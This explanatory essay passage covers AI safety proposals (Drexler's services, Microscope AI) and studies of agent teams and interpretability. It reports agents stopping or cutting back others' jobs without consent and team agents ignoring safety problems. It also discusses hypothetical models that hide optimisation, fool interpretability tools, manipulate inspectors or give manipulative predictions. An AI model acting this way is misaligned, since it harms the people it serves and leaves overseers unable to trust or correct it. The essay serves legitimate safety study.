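Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought his abstract model fitted events quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems, but one general model could now provide many services. He conceded that general agentic systems might be "more directly accessible than previously thought". The breadth of these models significantly weakened his argument that a single agent would be harder to build, though he didn't think it decisive.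 He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents would be more valuable or safer, but he expected people to develop such agents.

Karnofsky's expectation that software would stay a tool still looked plausible in 2023, when GPT-4 mostly just responded to people's requests, but it no longer does. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes teams of agents as the standard way to split up work and run long projects. Coding products include teams of agents that share a task list and message one another. OpenAI used many agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

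Branwen's forecast has therefore done better than Karnofsky's. Drexler was right that AI systems would divide up work, and he always allowed for agents among the services. But these systems are often copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions, rather than separate, specialised systems. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents.

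Two studies from late 2026 tested how well groups of agents work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

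The teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs when both used Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always do worse in teams, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, the only reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the program.

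Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for a single agent serving everyone. Some agents did too little; 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents ever acted in teams of 4, and only 10 percent did in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back one another's jobs without consent.

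These failures can be fixed, at least in the settings tested. In groups of 4 and 8, the Claude teams outperformed the single agent after adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. In a simulated clinic, better instructions alone raised the Opus 5 teams' success at booking urgent patients from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent achieved 84.3 percent.

Neither study tested Drexler's proposal, because the agents were general-purpose models rather than bounded services, and his design includes separate services for criticism and testing. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that harm got through partly because agents kept to their assigned tasks, and Drexler relies on task focus to keep each service safe. The safety lead and the lead agent both helped because they took responsibility for the whole job. On a large project, such a lead would closely resemble the directing service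 that worried Ngo, because it would need to understand the entire project and have power over the other systems.

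## What does Microscope AI add to the earlier proposals?

Karnofsky had hoped that people would be able to see how a program reached its answer, but deep learning made him less confident of that. Microscope AI depends entirely on this kind of understanding. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the idea. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published it in November 2019 after long conversations with Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied what happens inside neural networks. Hubinger warned that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's views.

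Olah thought people working on AI safety had simply accepted that they would have to build agents. In his alternative, developers train a model to predict data, and researchers use interpretability tools to find out what the model represents and computes internally. People then use these findings to decide what to do.

Olah explained the difference using Google Translate as an example. A user types in a sentence and gets a translation back, much as they would from a tool or an oracle. But the program can only translate well because it has learned a lot about both languages. A microscope would give a linguist access to that knowledge. The linguist might find a pattern in when people use the formal word for "you" that no grammar book describes. Someone who only reads translations would see the pattern's effects one sentence at a time and might never notice it.

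### Reading a whole network

Olah was unusual in thinking that people could understand a large network completely. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions for a machine. Olah imagined researchers doing the reverse, turning a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, explained in a comment that "faithful" meant people could replace the network with the code without losing accuracy.

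Olah's reason was that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people could understand all of them if they were willing to inspect every neuron. His team had found, for example, that many image-recognition networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the results.

Olah also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, up to a point. Very simple models are easy to understand. Slightly more capable ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. He thought this trend would continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien. This is a problem for Microscope AI,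 because the most valuable knowledge inside a model may be what people find hardest to understand.

Olah admitted that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and mostly agreed with Branwen that agents would be more competitive. He ranked microscopes last among four uses of interpretability, behind checking models for faults, designing them deliberately, and giving them feedback on how they reach their outputs. He still saw some hope that machine learning researchers would come to care more about understanding models than about benchmark scores, or that a group with a large lead over its rivals could rely on microscopes for quite some time.

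### Hubinger's assessment

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) judges Microscope AI on four criteria and adds a safeguard. During training, developers check that the model is only predicting, and not searching for whatever best achieves some goal (optimising). If they find any optimisation, they stop training.

**Outer alignment** is about whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. Hubinger thought Microscope AI, which is trained to predict accurately, probably fails this test. He relied on an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about an ideal predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict accurately to gain influence and then mislead people when it matters. No real computer could run this predictor, so Hubinger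 left open whether the problem would occur in practice.

**Inner alignment** is about whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. Microscope AI is meant to avoid this problem by producing a model that pursues no objective. But predicting a skilled chess player's next move may require working out which move is best, which is optimisation. Hubinger did not know whether developers could sensibly distinguish modelling the world from optimising. Even if they could, their tools would have to detect optimisation before the model could hide it.

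**Training competitiveness** is about whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. The success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, suggested that training predictors would be competitive. Hubinger was unsure whether extracting what the predictors had learned would be competitive too.

**Performance competitiveness** means whether the finished system could do what people want from AGI. Hubinger had the most doubt about Microscope AI on this criterion. Microscope AI can't control a robot's hand. Like Drexler's plan to leave strategy to people, it may suit a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, better than thousands of small ones. Hubinger also suggested using it for AI research. That example looks weaker now that agents do so much programming, because research involves many small steps as well as a few large decisions.

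### Comparison with the earlier proposals

| | What people receive | Who makes the plan | Do people need to understand the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The best-scoring action, with an explanation | The tool | Partly, to check its reasoning |
| Oracle AI | An answer | People, unless they ask for a plan | No |
| CAIS | Completed tasks | People, with help from planning services | No |
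| Microscope AI | Knowledge found inside a model | People | Yes |

Microscope AI, like Tool AI, leaves action to people. Karnofsky's program would score a list of actions and report the best. Microscope AI would do neither, which removes the planner that worried Yudkowsky and the summary that Armstrong considered nearly the whole problem, but people have to think of the plans themselves. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on Hubinger's post, wanted an interface that could search a model's causal pathways for ways to reach a desired result. This would be useful, but it would bring back much of Karnofsky's search over actions.

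An oracle also supplies knowledge, but its designers must give it an incentive to produce useful answers. Another commenter argued that a microscope needs no such incentive because it "cannot help but understand", and Olah agreed that this makes microscopes safer. A third commenter replied that training also rewards a microscope's model for good predictions, so the difference is in how people use the model afterwards. This seems right, since the same trained network could serve as an oracle or a microscope. Its owners might be tempted to save time by just reading its outputs.

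An oracle must also choose the small part of the truth that will help the person asking. With a microscope, the interpreter has to decide which of a model's many features to examine and how to describe them. Researchers may give that job to another AI system, because there are too many features for people to examine by hand. People would then be relying on an AI's choice of what to tell them, as they do with an oracle.

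Drexler and Olah both denied that people have to build agents. Drexler was willing to use services whose internal workings nobody understands, as long as people limit their tasks, test them and have other services check their work. Microscope AI, by contrast, is useless if nobody can understand the model. The two approaches could still work together, since a collection of services could include one that trains predictive models and others that help people inspect them.

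### Where the safety comes from

Byrnes argued in his comment that the important safety feature of Microscope AI is that it doesn't model the effects of its outputs. A system that never predicts how people will react to an answer can't choose the answer for its effect on them. In the heating example, it would have no basis for choosing the false report about the boiler. An agent can't work this way, because even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its motors will do. But an oracle could, and Scientist AI is an attempt to build such an oracle.

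*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) had already proposed training a model only to fill in hidden parts of a fixed dataset, with people deciding separately how to use what it learned. Byrnes argued that such a model wouldn't try to make the world easier to predict. When it makes a mistake, training changes it in whatever way would have improved that past prediction, so training doesn't reward it for influencing future data. If he is right, people don't need to look inside a model to get this kind of safety. Inspection is still useful for checking that the model has this property, and for extracting knowledge without training the model to communicate.

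Byrnes later became less confident in this argument and eventually said he was no longer excited about the approach. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) describes how it could fail. If people place a predictor in an interactive setting, it may include those interactions in its world-model and start giving manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

A microscope would also be dangerous if training had produced a goal-directed process inside the model. Byrnes half-joked about training a model in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging the computer up to inspect it. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious system could have left traps on the hard drive to manipulate the people who examined it. Olah and his co-authors had also warned that if developers train a model to look good under their interpretability tools, it may learn to fool those tools.

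A harmless model could still contain dangerous knowledge. A model that reveals how a virus infects cells could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. What people learn about the model itself could also help them build more capable agents. Olah accepted that interpretability probably speeds up AI development, but was willing to bet that its benefits would outweigh this downside.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

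In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn something new from a model's internals. The model was AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. Before each move, it compares possible sequences of moves.

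The researchers recorded the network's internal activity for the sequence AlphaZero preferred and for worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in this activity that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity for the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ is the activity for a worse one. They reversed the inequality when looking for something the plan avoided. Many directions can meet these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to involve few neurons. They treated each direction as a possible concept.

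Most of these concepts were not worth teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers showed examples of each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and tested that version on new examples. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because they did not consistently fit AlphaZero's games better than games between humans. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both stages.

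Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
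| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which allowed White to give up its queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage.

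Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The sample of four grandmasters was small, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group practised on other puzzles to rule this out. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions to show, but the grandmasters received no description of any concept and learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. The study therefore supports a mixture of microscope and oracle. It also relied on players who were exceptionally good at finding patterns in examples, and on a game in which a program can reliably judge the answers.

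### Finding signs of disease in medical data

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied the idea to medicine. They used three specialised models to convert abdominal scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results into long lists of numbers. These lists help predict disease, but a single number may reflect several unrelated findings, so people can't easily tell what it means.

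The researchers separated the findings with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each list as a combination of features. A sparse autoencoder may learn hundreds or thousands of features, but it uses only a few for any one patient and must rebuild the original list from those few. Because each feature appears only in some patients, researchers can try to name it by comparing patients who have it with patients who don't. For example, one feature corresponded to a scarred liver with swollen veins.

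Glyph found 4,285 features in data from 14,652 patients. The researchers tested each feature against 141 diagnoses patients might receive one to four years after a scan, which makes 604,185 possible associations. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone could produce about 30,000 false findings, so they divided the threshold by the number of tests. This left 4,463 associations, involving 397 features that predicted a higher risk of at least one later disease.

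They then looked for the same associations in other patients, using a less strict threshold. They found 69.3 percent of them again in an internal test group and 74.3 percent at a second site. At a third site, where few patients had laboratory results, they tested only the associations from scans and reports, and found 54.7 percent of those again.

Many of these features were signs of general illness. Fluid in the abdomen can appear to predict liver cancer, for example, because a scarred liver can lead to both. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, smoking and related features, only 26.8 percent of the original associations remained. Holland and colleagues point out that even those are associations, not causes. A doctor could use them to identify patients at risk without knowing what treatment would reduce that risk.

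The most intriguing result was a pattern in scans of the liver and bile ducts that was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and with 52 of them after adjustment. The researchers could not fully explain the pattern, and suggest that the model may have learned a sign of disease that doctors had not recognised. If so, using the model as a microscope has revealed something new, but people still have to work out what it means.

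Glyph also shows how much work remains after looking inside a model. The researchers got new things to measure from the features, but learned which ones predicted disease by comparing them with hospital records. Olah hoped to read such relationships from the model itself.

### What people still can't read

Both studies produced useful knowledge from a small part of what a model had learned. The safety check in Hubinger's version is much more demanding, because a goal-directed process could be in any part nobody has examined. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. Failing to find deception is therefore weak evidence that a model contains none.

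Researchers may also be examining a sparse autoencoder's features rather than the model's own. The autoencoder is a simplified stand-in for part of the model, and it can reproduce the model's internal activity without working in the same way. It may contain features that the model lacks, or miss some that the model has.

Even a careful explanation of a network may turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained to do a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained in 2023 how the networks did it, another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a model that predicts how diseases develop or economies change.

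The amount of computation required is another obstacle. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of processor time on a language model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. The survey describes extending it to the largest models as intractable for now. Methods that need less computation usually give only a rough picture. Olah's plan to inspect every neuron is therefore still far from feasible for the models that people could learn the most from.

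Better inspection tools might not be enough, because capable models could learn to store information in ways that resist inspection. Developers would make this more likely by training a model to pass the same tests they use to examine it. To keep a microscope trustworthy, they would need to hold back some tests from training and discard a model that failed them instead of training it until it passed.
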